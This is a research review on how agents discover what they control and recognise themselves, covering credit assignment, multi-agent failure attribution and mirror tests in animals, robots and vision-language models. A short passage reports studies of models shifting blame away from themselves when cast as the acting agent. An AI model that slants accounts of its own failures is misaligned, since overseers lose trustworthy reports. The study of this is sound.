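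### Telling control from coincidence

All of these methods can mistake correlation for control. Suppose a player and a guard both run left whenever an alarm sounds. The guard's movements then help predict the player's key presses, even though the player has no influence over the guard. A network that learns by predicting actions might therefore identify the guard as the character the player controls. The risk grows as an agent's play becomes more regular, because its actions then depend more closely on what is happening around it.

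Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, deal with this by making the agent act at random for a while. They say that an agent controls an observed quantity *o* if setting an action changes the later distribution of *o*:

P(oₜ₊ₕ | do(aₜ = u)) ≠ P(oₜ₊ₕ)

The "do" means someone sets the action to *u* regardless of the circumstances, rather than observing that the agent chose *u*. Random actions don't depend on the alarm, so the guard's movements no longer match them.

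In one procedure, the agent first makes 80 runs with smooth, wave-like actions and 80 with random ones, each lasting 200 steps. For every number it observes, it measures the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests statistically whether the two sets of runs differ. It then learns its task using only the numbers for which they differ.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies. They mixed each body's observations, such as joint positions, with up to 100 irrelevant signals, many of which imitated the real ones. In 11 of 12 settings, the agent did as well as one that received only the real observations. One task was to reach a target with an arm described by six numbers. With 50 irrelevant signals added, an agent using all the signals scored 12, one using action prediction scored 28, and one using random probing scored 929.

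Liu and colleagues blame the score of 28 on two irrelevant signals among the six that action prediction selected. But because it could select only six, it must also have left out two relevant ones, and their absence may explain much of the poor result.

A more direct test recreated the alarm with a hidden signal that influenced both the agent's actions and 12 irrelevant observations. The accuracy of action prediction fell from 0.87 to 0.73 (1 is perfect), while that of random probing stayed at about 0.94. But probing took about 32,000 steps, and acting at random could damage a real robot. Probing also assumes that what the agent controls doesn't change in the meantime.

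Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, compare the effects of each action with those of doing nothing. Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. The lamp sometimes changes by itself, but flipping the power switch makes the power far more likely to change without affecting how the colour changes. Their method applies the same comparison to images, and recovered the separately controllable variables in three simple grid games. It requires an action that does nothing, and can find only variables that respond to some action.

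A list of controllable things is not enough for an agent to identify itself. The lamp's power and colour both respond to the agent, but the lamp is not its body. The agent also needs a way to distinguish its hand from the lamp it switches on. Bellemare and colleagues made this distinction by assuming that the avatar is a single thing that moves smoothly.

### What an agent cannot control but needs to know

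An agent that has separated what it controls from everything else can ignore the rest when it plans. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a robot controller that splits its internal model of a scene into a part that responds to actions and a part that doesn't. It plans with only the first part, so movement in the background can't disturb its planning. This suits an arm that has to reach a fixed goal in front of a distracting background.

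An agent that ignored everything it can't control would do badly in Freeway, because the chicken has to avoid cars it can't control. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) examines the hardest version of this problem, in which the right action depends on a signal that the agent can't control and that changes unpredictably, such as a randomly timed traffic light. Methods based on control discard the signal because the agent can't affect it, and methods based on prediction discard it because the agent can't predict it. The agent can learn that the signal matters only from the reward. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues doesn't expose this problem because every signal they added was irrelevant by design. In a game with traffic, an agent would do better to keep the whole scene and mark its own place in it, as the 2012 method did.

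### Learning a theory of the game

People learn a new game in minutes, and an agent called EMPA comes close to matching them. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes how EMPA learns a game's rules as a short program that specifies how each class of object moves, what happens when two classes touch and how the game ends. With ten classes of object there are more than 10³⁷ possible programs, and EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find one that explains what it has seen. It explores by making objects collide if it has not yet seen their classes touch, then plans by running the program forward.

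EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of 90 games. DDQN, a successor to DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of them. But Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA information about which object was its avatar, what type of avatar it was and what it could shoot. The 300 human players didn't have this information. They saw plain coloured blocks and knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar, so their learning times include any time they spent working out which block they controlled. The results therefore support EMPA's way of exploring and planning, but provide no evidence that it can identify itself.

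Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could learn which object is its avatar if they gave it a larger set of hypotheses. That seems plausible for these games, because one of perhaps ten colours responds to the arrow keys, and a few key presses would usually reveal which one.

Knowing which object is the avatar is also not enough to learn quickly. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a carefully tuned DDQN a separate input layer for each type of object, including the avatar. It still solved only 28% of the levels it attempted in games of the same kind, compared with 64% for EMPA and 75% for people.

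The identical red squares would be harder for EMPA than a game with ten colours. EMPA assumes that all objects in a class have the same causal powers, so it cannot represent one red square responding to the arrow keys while the other three don't. Tsividis and colleagues suggest extending the model to infer subtypes within a class when objects that look alike behave differently. EMPA would need something like this to identify which square it controls.

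## How mistakes about oneself spoil learning from outcomes

An agent that mistakes another red square for its own will plan from the wrong place and may also learn the wrong lessons from its results. Learning from results requires credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier actions, and whose, deserve credit or blame for an outcome.

Learning from outcomes is difficult partly because a reward can come long after the action that earned it. If a player makes forty moves and then scores, perhaps only the third move mattered, because it picked up a key. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that policy gradient methods, a standard family of learning algorithms, credit an action with whatever rewards come after it. This is right on average, but so noisy that an agent may need a lot of experience to learn which moves helped. The noise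 increases when the agent's actions affect only a small part of the outcome.

To learn from a reward, an agent has to work out which of its moves helped and, when several agents act at once, whose action mattered. It can't do either if it mixes up its own moves with someone else's. This requirement is easy to overlook in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the training software stores each action next to the reward that followed. The risk arises when an agent has to tell from a screen or a transcript what it did and what reward it received.

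### A worked example

Suppose that two squares stand in separate corridors with an exit at each end. A square that leaves by the right exit earns a point, which flashes above it, and the left exit earns nothing. The agent controls square 1 but believes that it controls square 2. It keeps an estimate of how many points each key will earn it, starting at 0.5 for both keys. After each round it updates the estimate for the key it pressed:

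new value = old value + 0.2 × (points − old value)

In the first round the agent presses left. Square 1 leaves by the left exit and earns nothing, while square 2, which another player controls, leaves by the right exit and earns a point. The agent mistakes that point for its own and raises the value of pressing left from 0.5 to 0.6. Had it known it was square 1, it would have lowered the value to 0.4.

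The mistake can then sustain itself. An agent that always presses the key with the higher value will press left again, and if square 2 keeps scoring, the value of left will reach 0.84 after five rounds, though its true value is 0. If the agent sometimes presses right, that will also seem to earn a point every time, because square 2 scores whatever the agent does. Both values will approach 1, and the agent will have no reason to prefer the key that works.

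The harm from this mistake depends on what the agent records. If it recorded the movement it saw instead of the key it pressed, it would conclude that moving right earns points, which is also true for square 1. It would have learned by imitation without knowing it. But this conclusion would be wrong if the rewarding exit in square 1's corridor were on the left.

An agent can make the same wrong update even when it knows which entity it is. Suppose it knows that it is square 1, but the game shows only the team's total. It presses left, the total rises by one, and the value of left again goes up to 0.6. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call rewards that come from teammates' unseen behaviour "spurious reward signals". A bad value estimate alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has misidentified itself.

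### Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise

The usual remedy is the difference reward, which is the team's outcome minus the outcome if this agent had acted otherwise. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it for agent *a* as

Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ))

Here *r* is the team's reward, *s* is the state, *u* is the set of everyone's actions, *u*⁻ᵃ is that set without agent *a*'s action, and *c*ᵃ is a default action, such as standing still. In the example, the team earns one point when the agent presses left and would also have earned one if the agent had stood still. The difference is 0, so the value of left correctly falls to 0.4. Pressing right earns the team two points instead of one, a difference of 1.

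According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the reward for one agent in a group should be "factored", so that whenever it rises the whole group benefits, and "learnable", so that the agent can learn to increase it. The group's total reward is factored but hard to learn from when the group is large. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes how subtracting a term from that total can remove some of the noise that the other agents cause. The reward stays factored because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent actually did.

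The formula doesn't correct for an agent's mistake about its identity. If the agent works out what would have happened had square 2 stood still, it gets 1 − 0 = 1 and again credits its own left press with a point. The agent can avoid this error if it can replay the round with a different key press, because the game then determines which square responds. Bellemare and colleagues used saved games in much the same way to find the pixels that an Atari agent controls.

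### What the methods assume about who did what

Replaying requires a simulator and an extra run for each agent, and someone has to choose the default action. COMA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, replaces the replay with a critic, a network that learns during training to predict the team's future reward, *Q*. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus a counterfactual baseline, which is the average prediction over all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each:

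Aᵃ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) × Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

The sum runs over the agent's possible actions *u′*, and πᵃ(*u′* | τᵃ) is the probability that it chooses *u′* given its history τᵃ. If the agent in the corridor presses each key half the time and square 2 always goes right, a correct critic predicts 1 for left and 2 for right. The baseline is 1.5, so left gets a credit of −0.5 and right gets +0.5.

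Sunehag and colleagues instead train a network to express the team's value as a sum of one term per agent, where each term depends only on what that agent has observed and done. The table compares the assumptions behind these methods.

| Method | Source of an agent's credit | What the method takes as known |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's result | The agent's own actions |
| Difference reward | The result minus a replay without the agent's action | Which agent took each action, and a default action |
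| COMA | A learned prediction minus its average over the agent's actions | The other agents' actions and the agent's ID |
| Value decomposition | A learned share of the team's value | Each agent's own observations and actions, and in some versions its role |

All of these methods assume that it is already known which agent is which. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) lists an agent ID among the inputs to COMA's critic, along with the other agents' actions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that a baseline leaves the learning signal unbiased if it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Checking this condition requires knowing which action is the agent's.

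A network given the right ID may not use it well. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight simulated firefighting units (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) to contain a randomly spreading fire. The simulator could replay any moment with the same random events, so Moghaddasi could calculate exactly how much burning each unit's work had prevented in a step. Rewarding each unit for the burning it prevented led to a final burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% under a shared reward, and did better in all eight pairs of runs. Credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

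Moghaddasi then checked four trained critics against replays that continued to the end of the fire. The critics predicted the team's results well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for all three types of unit, even though their inputs included each unit's identity and type. The replays were too noisy to establish the correct rankings, but it would be surprising if an aircraft and a hand crew had nearly the same ranking.

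### Carrying a wrong lesson forward in ka59

A language-model agent can learn during a task without any change to its network, because it reads its earlier reasoning and notes before making its next decision. Developers can also use its transcript in training. *Self-Credit* (2026) trains models to cite which of their own turns helped, then gives those turns more credit. On a test of searching for answers, a small model trained this way scored 40.6%, compared with 32.5% when randomly chosen turns got the credit. The model can choose well among its turns here, but it doesn't have to work out which turns are its own.

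A wrong lesson can persist after a lucky win. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the *ARC-AGI-3* benchmark, reviewed 160 replays with the models' reasoning in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In a run of the game ka59, which has two characters and two target outlines, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. ARC Prize attributes the win to a coincidence between this misreading and a forgiving level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but by then Opus had turned its theory into the rule "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

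This is a failure of credit assignment, since the model treated a win as evidence for a theory that hadn't caused it. It may also have been a failure of self-identification, depending on what the click does, which ARC Prize does not explain. ARC Prize does report that GPT-5.5 correctly recognised a "switchable second character" in the same game. If a click switches control to that character, Opus mistook a change of avatar for a movement of the same avatar. In both cases the active character would suddenly be somewhere else, but its old position would be empty after a teleport and still occupied after a switch.

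An agent can catch such errors by testing its theory against everything that has happened so far. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program and checks it against the recorded history. When a prediction fails, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model the counterexample. The newer Opus 5 solved all 25 public games with this harness, but that score comes from final replays, after it had already worked on the games. In Wu's comparison runs without the harness, the agents rebuilt parts of it, so the result doesn't establish how much the checks helped.

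### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team of language-model agents fails, its developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 agent teams. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistaken action that, if replaced with a correct one, would have turned the failure into a success. This comparison is much like a difference reward. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs by reading them, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases.

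OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step only 14.2% of the time with the best method, judging the log one step at a time. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the right step about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing.

Some of these failures may be impossible to attribute from the logs alone. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full records. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the system, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%.

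The table shows how results vary with the data and the method.

| Data | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | GPT-4o, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Agent that searches the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When, short logs (2026) | Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long logs (2026) | Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the Opus 5 results. Newer models have clearly improved, but the comparison with 2025 is rough because the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while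 the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. Models may therefore make some of their mistakes in assigning blame because they fail to use information they already have.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that learns from labelled failures to rank the steps in a log by their wording. The program found the right step in 90.9% of failures where researchers had planted the errors, but in only 27.1% of TraceElephant's failures, which arose naturally. Planted errors probably leave clearer signs in the text, so high scores on them are poor evidence of how well a program would do on ordinary failures.

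Which agent is to blame also depends on a convention about responsibility. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered up to that point. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is to blame if correcting its invention would have saved the task.

### Evidence on mistaken identity and blame

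These benchmarks measure how well a model assigns blame among other agents. The model reads the log from outside, and the log usually includes the name of the agent responsible for each step, so the model never has to work out which agent is itself.

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether ambiguous failures were caused by the agent or by its circumstances. Each model judged every failure twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside observer. In 100 failures between agents, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 26, and in 23 of those it blamed circumstances when it was in the agent's role and blamed the agent when it was the observer. So a model's judgment can depend on which participant it takes itself to be. But the failures had no correct answer by design, and no model was mistaken about its role,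 because the researchers assigned the roles.

Apparent bias can also have a simpler cause, such as how far an agent is from the fault it is tracing. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents working for three companies seemed to excuse their own company. GPT agents traced a fault correctly 13% of the time when it began in their own company and 44% when it began elsewhere. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for distance from the fault.

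Models can confuse their own information with another's. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, linked the internal memories of two copies of a model, and one copy then gave its partner's assignment as its own in about half of its answers. But Xu tested what the copies said about themselves, not what they learned from outcomes.

No study found so far isolates an agent's mistake about which entity it is as the cause of bad credit assignment. The worked example shows that such a mistake can have this effect, and ka59 may be a real case, but nobody has measured how often it happens or how much it harms learning. A simple experiment with the two corridors could test whether the mistake is the cause. Every agent would see the same key presses, movements and points, but half would be told correctly that they are square 1, and the other half would be told falsely that they are square 2. If only the agents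 given the false label came to value the left key, the mistake about identity would be the cause.

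## Robots and simulated bodies that must recognise themselves

An animal or robot in front of a mirror must work out which of the bodies in view is its own when nothing marks it, much like a player looking down on several red squares. The psychologist Gordon Gallup (1970) reported in *Chimpanzees* that chimpanzees used to mirrors seemed to recognise their own reflections and that monkeys did not. Researchers have since given versions of the same test to children, dolphins, fish, robots and language models.

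### The mirror test in animals

*The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, describes how Gallup put a full-length mirror outside the cages of individually housed chimpanzees for ten days. The chimpanzees first treated the reflection as another chimpanzee and made social displays at it. After a few days they began to use it to groom parts of their bodies they could see only in the mirror. Gallup then anaesthetised them and dabbed a red dye, which they could neither smell nor feel, above one eye and on the top of the opposite ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until Gallup put the mirror back. Then they looked at their reflections and guided their fingers to the marks, and some smelled their fingers afterwards. Macaques of three species never used the mirror to touch the marks, even after three weeks with it.

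Most children pass a similar test by the age of two. Researchers disagree about which other species pass. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* lists claims for elephants, dolphins, horses and magpies, but says that only the evidence for chimpanzees, and to a lesser degree orangutans, is generally accepted.

Researchers also disagree about what passing the mirror test means. Gallup called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form" in his 1970 report, according to the magazine Nautilus. He and his colleagues argue that an animal can't work out whose image it is looking at unless it already has a sense of self. They define self-awareness, in its simplest form, as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. They think self-awareness also lets an animal infer what others know and want.

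The rival explanation is that the animal matches movement to sight. It feels its arm rise, sees an arm rise in the mirror at the same moment, and learns that the two go together. This is a contingency, in the terms used for the red squares, and the animal can learn it without any idea of how it looks to others.

Two simpler explanations of the mirror-test results have not held up well. In 1981, Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at dots on their own bodies that they could see only in a mirror. Gallup and colleagues reply that this is like teaching someone the answers to an IQ test, that others have struggled to repeat the result, and that the pigeons never used the mirror to preen. In 1994, Heyes suggested that chimpanzees touch their faces more as the anaesthetic wears off, and so hit the marks by accident. But the touching peaks as soon as the mirror appears, and the chimpanzees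 touch the marked eyebrow and ear far more than the unmarked ones.

These replies make it unlikely that the animals passed by accident or through repeated training. They don't settle the main dispute, because an animal that had learned during its ten days with the mirror to match its movements to what it saw would also reach for the marks at once. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* argues that learning by association can't easily explain a pass, since the animals receive no training. The lack of training counts against learning through rewards, but an animal can notice without a reward that the image moves when it does.

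Mirror test results also conflict with other evidence about consciousness. *Through the looking glass*, a study of dolphins, points out that macaques and carrion crows show the same behavioural and neural signs of conscious perception as humans. Yet carrion crows fail the mirror test, and researchers dispute whether macaques can pass it. If both kinds of evidence are sound, an animal can be conscious of what it sees and still fail the test.

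### How Nico sorted what it saw

Robots can be used to test the matching explanation because an engineer knows exactly what is in the program. Gold and Scassellati programmed the robot Nico to show that matching alone could be enough for self-recognition. Nico applied Bayesian inference to each object's movement to decide whether the object was inanimate, Nico itself or another agent.

Nico's software first removed everything from the camera image that had not moved since the experiment began. It discarded patches smaller than 100 pixels as noise, followed the rest from frame to frame, and noted about nine times a second whether each one was moving. Every patch started with an 80% chance of being inanimate and a 10% chance each of being Nico or another agent. The program then multiplied each of these by the probability of what it saw:

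P(self | evidence) ∝ 0.1 × Πₜ P(mₜ | φₜ)

Here *m*ₜ records whether the patch moved at moment *t*, and φₜ records whether the robot's motors were running. With the rates Nico learned, a patch that moves in a single frame while the motors run has a better than even chance of being Nico, about a one in three chance of being another agent, and about a one in eight chance of being inanimate.

The robot takes longer to tell itself from another agent, because a person who is already moving will probably keep moving, and so will the robot's own arm while its motors are running. The informative moments are when the motors start and stop. Suppose that the arm moves for one second in every five. A still patch is then five or six times more likely to begin moving just as the motors start if it is part of the robot than if it is part of another agent. A moving patch is about two and a half times more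 likely to stop just as the motors stop if it is part of the robot.

Gold and Scassellati's earlier paper, *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, relied on the time delay between the robot's action and the motion it saw. They say that the Bayesian program makes far fewer mistakes than this method when a person moves at the same time as the robot. Because of poor vision, the software often lost track of the arm and treated it as a new object when it reappeared, but it quickly classified the arm correctly again. While Nico was learning, light fixtures and students walking past the laboratory provided distractions.

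Scassellati told the Yale Alumni Magazine that Nico used "this dumb simple algorithm". Nico has no social understanding, so an agent doesn't need any to classify its mirror image as itself. Gold and Scassellati suggest that the mirror test may measure only how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

The result shows that Nico's method is sufficient for self-recognition, but not that chimpanzees use it. Nico learned in four minutes, whereas children take nearly two years to pass the mirror test and chimpanzees usually need a few days with a mirror. Gold and Scassellati think animals may learn more complicated models, which take longer to learn and may include expectations about position that a mirror violates.

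Nico also did only part of the test. It had no representation of its own appearance, so it couldn't have detected a new red mark. It also couldn't have reached for the mark, because it had no way to convert a point in the mirror into a point on its body. Its software ignored anything that stayed still, so it could classify its arm but not the rest of its body. Gold and Scassellati expect these gaps to be fairly easy to fill.

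### Robots that learn a model of their bodies

A robot can learn how the position of each joint affects what its camera sees, and then use this self-model to predict the image that a movement should produce. Comparing each candidate with the prediction is a stricter test than checking only whether it moves when the robot does. The stricter test would reject an arm that starts and stops with the robot's motors but swings the wrong way, whereas Nico's program would accept it.

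*BrainCog (2022)* describes a test in which three blue robots that look exactly alike move their arms at random in front of one mirror, and each has to find its own image. During training, each robot learns how the angle of its arm relates to the angle of motion it sees. It then predicts how its reflection should move and picks the image whose movement best matches the prediction. Because the robots can't tell their images apart by appearance, this works only if they move independently.

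*Robot in the mirror* describes another strategy, treating the body as whatever is always there. A robot that moves around sees many rooms but the same arm, so it can learn to recognise the arm by its constancy. This would work less well for a robot fixed to a workbench, because the bench is always there too. Other robots have used explicit logical reasoning to pass a mirror test, or have predicted the consequences of their actions and counted small errors as evidence that they were seeing themselves. *Robot in the mirror* notes that in most of these projects, researchers had largely engineered the self-recognition. Gallup's objection to the trained pigeons applies here too, because a robot designed to pass the test provides little evidence of a more general ability.

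Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, describe a robot that learned from brief video of its own movements to predict the shape of its body and how its motors would move it, without an engineer's description of its joints. The robot could then plan movements inside this learned simulation, and detect and adapt to damage when its real body stopped matching the predictions.

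A model of this kind could supply what Nico lacked, since a robot that can predict where its hand will be can guide the hand to a mark. But the training video shows the robot itself, so the robot doesn't have to work out which of several bodies is its own. Learning what one's body can do is a separate task from picking it out from others, though success at the first makes the second easier.

### Reaching for a mark

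*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated version of Gallup's experiment to 18 general-purpose vision-language models, which nobody had designed to pass a mirror test. A fixed camera shows a body, a hand that the model can move in six directions, and a mirror that reveals a mark on the body. The model has to bring the hand to the mark within ten more moves than the shortest route requires. The difficulty levels use the same scenes and differ only in the prompt.

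| What the prompt provides | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| A mirror is present, plus a template for reasoning about it | 0.50 |
| A mirror is present | 0.27 |
| No mention of the mirror | 0.00 |
| No mention of the mirror, or that the mark is on the model's own body | Close to 0 |

People reached the mark every time. Averaged over all four levels, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 17% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for random movement. Many of the smaller models made less progress than random movement did. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can mistake the reflected body for the real one and keep steering the hand towards the reflection.

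The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative because they differ only in whether the model is told there is a mirror. Without that information, GPT-4.1 fell from 27% to 0%. It could sometimes work out the geometry when it knew that part of the scene was a reflection, but it didn't realise this by itself in time to act on it.

Tracking which hand moves would not have been enough, because the reflection looks like the real hand and moves with it. The model has to detect that one hand is part of a scene behind glass. It also has few spare moves for experiments.

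### Eight models and a hidden colour

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) used a first-person camera instead. In its benchmark, introduced earlier as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a vision-language model controls a simulated humanoid and has to go to whichever of three coloured cubes matches its body, which it can't see directly. The model has up to 100 steps. At each step, it receives the current image, its position and a short history, and it can move forward or back, turn by 30 degrees or declare that it has finished.

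Eight models each played 21 episodes in each of five conditions, 840 in total. The first condition is a room with an unlabelled mirror, and the second is the same room without the mirror. In the third, the mirror is back, but the prompt begins by telling the model that it is a robot of a different colour. In the fourth, one to six other robots share the room and may be the same colour as the model's body. In the fifth, clutter and moving robots partly block the mirror, and the model reports its colour instead of choosing a cube. The table gives the share of episodes in which each model was right.

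| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False text | Other robots | Blocked mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
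| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | about 0.10 |

With 21 episodes, most of these figures have a standard error of about 0.1, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Stronger models generally did better, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the plain mirrored room.

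Sonnet's score of 52% (11 of 21) without a mirror can't be self-identification, because nothing in the room showed Sonnet its own colour. Guessing could produce a similar score. A model that picked one of the three cubes at random would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time, and if all eight models had guessed, there would have been a 37% chance that at least one did this well. Most of the other models scored below one third because they often ran out of steps without choosing.

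Sonnet named a colour for itself in every episode without a mirror, despite having no evidence. The prompt encouraged this because it still instructed the model to identify its colour "using mirror evidence", which implied that there was a mirror. A fairer control would have let the model answer that it couldn't tell.

The mirror still helped Sonnet. It was right in 19 episodes with the mirror and 11 without, and a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. If Sonnet guessed whenever it didn't know its colour, and guessed as well as it did without the mirror, it knew its colour in about 80% of the mirrored episodes. The mirror made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded nine times with it and eight without.

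Even a real success in the first room is limited evidence of self-recognition, because only one robot is ever visible there. A model can find the right cube by matching that robot's colour, without having to distinguish itself from other robots.

### Looking at the mirror and using it

Almost all the models looked at the mirror, but several still failed. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in all 21 episodes of the first condition and correctly named its own colour at some point in 19, but chose the right cube in only 12. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that weaker models find the mirror but fail to extract or use what it shows.

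The detailed results suggest that models often fail after identifying their own colour. Ministral named its colour correctly in 14 episodes but chose the right cube in only two. It finished just three episodes before running out of steps, and was right in two of those, so its low score reflects difficulty reaching a cube and stopping more than difficulty reading the mirror. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished every episode and named the right colour in 16, but chose the right cube in nine, so in at least seven episodes it identified its colour and still chose the wrong cube.

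The record of when models looked in the mirror is probably incomplete, too. Across all eight models, the software recorded no look before the decision in 28 episodes of the first condition, yet the model was right in 14 of them (50%). In the room with no mirror, the same models were right in 31 of 168 episodes (18%). Guessing should work equally well in both rooms, so some of those 14 successes probably followed a glimpse that the software did not count.

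The same fault would inflate the figures for unsupported claims. Sonnet supposedly named a colour before seeing the mirror in 13 of its 21 episodes, but its first answer was right in at least nine of them, far more than guessing would explain.

### False text, other robots and a blocked mirror

Sonnet's successes fell from 19 to 3 when the prompt gave it the wrong colour, although it saw the mirror every time. It named its true colour at some point in only six episodes. GPT 5.1 was right in 11 episodes both with and without the false text. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour in 20 of 21 episodes but chose the right cube in seven.

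Sonnet's result shows that a false label can outweigh what a model sees, but it isn't clear that trusting the label is a failure of reasoning. The label was the first line of the system prompt, where developers normally tell a model the facts about its role. However, the task instruction asked the model to use the mirror, and enough clear views should outweigh any label that an agent doesn't trust completely. Sonnet had the mirror in view for about 37 steps per episode. It corrected itself in only one of the eight episodes where it first adopted the false colour, or another wrong one, before the mirror came into view.

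The condition with other robots in the room is the closest to a test of self-identification, because the model has to choose among several bodies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 15 of 21 episodes, and Sonnet and Qwen in 14 each, all better than guessing. Ziliotto and colleagues designed this condition so that a model would have to find the reflection that moves when it does, but the scores don't show that the models did this. A model might instead work out from the geometry of the room which reflection should be its own, or see its true colour on most of the robots in view. A stricter test would have the model turn left or right and then point to its reflection, and would compare its accuracy before and after the turn.

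The last condition is the hardest to interpret. The model is told to "explore the room and observe distractor robots" but is never asked for its own colour, although the required answer has a field called "identification". Most models left their colour unknown or gave none. Sonnet answered correctly 10 times out of 21, well above the guessing rate of about one in ten. But the other models' low scores may come from an unclear task as much as from a blocked view.

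### Mistaking reflections for things

An agent can fail a mirror test because it doesn't understand mirrors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, examined this by adding one mirror, two mirrors or a mirrored tabletop to eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks. They didn't ask the robots to recognise themselves. On average, all five control systems they tested did worse with every mirror arrangement.

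| Control system | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 63% | 53% | 48% |
| VPP2 | 73% | 33% | 35% | 28% |
| WALL-OSS | 68% | 22% | 15% | 25% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 61% | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 67% | 16% | 10% | 4% |

A mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated some trials with plain panels of the same size. In 42 matched trials, Awomo-0.5 failed with two mirrors but succeeded with the panels, and in three it did the opposite. The robots seemed to reach for reflected objects or misjudge where the real ones were. The performance of two other systems on a real robot arm declined similarly.

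GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that operates the robot through software tools, lost the least. It touched the mirrors in 55% of episodes with one mirror and 85% with two, so it was no better at avoiding them. In a separate task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block away from its own reflection. Astra succeeded in all 15 attempts, repeatedly changing direction after it hit the mirror. It seems to have treated contact as evidence about which block was real. An agent can test its own reflection in the same way, by reaching out to check whether it touches glass.

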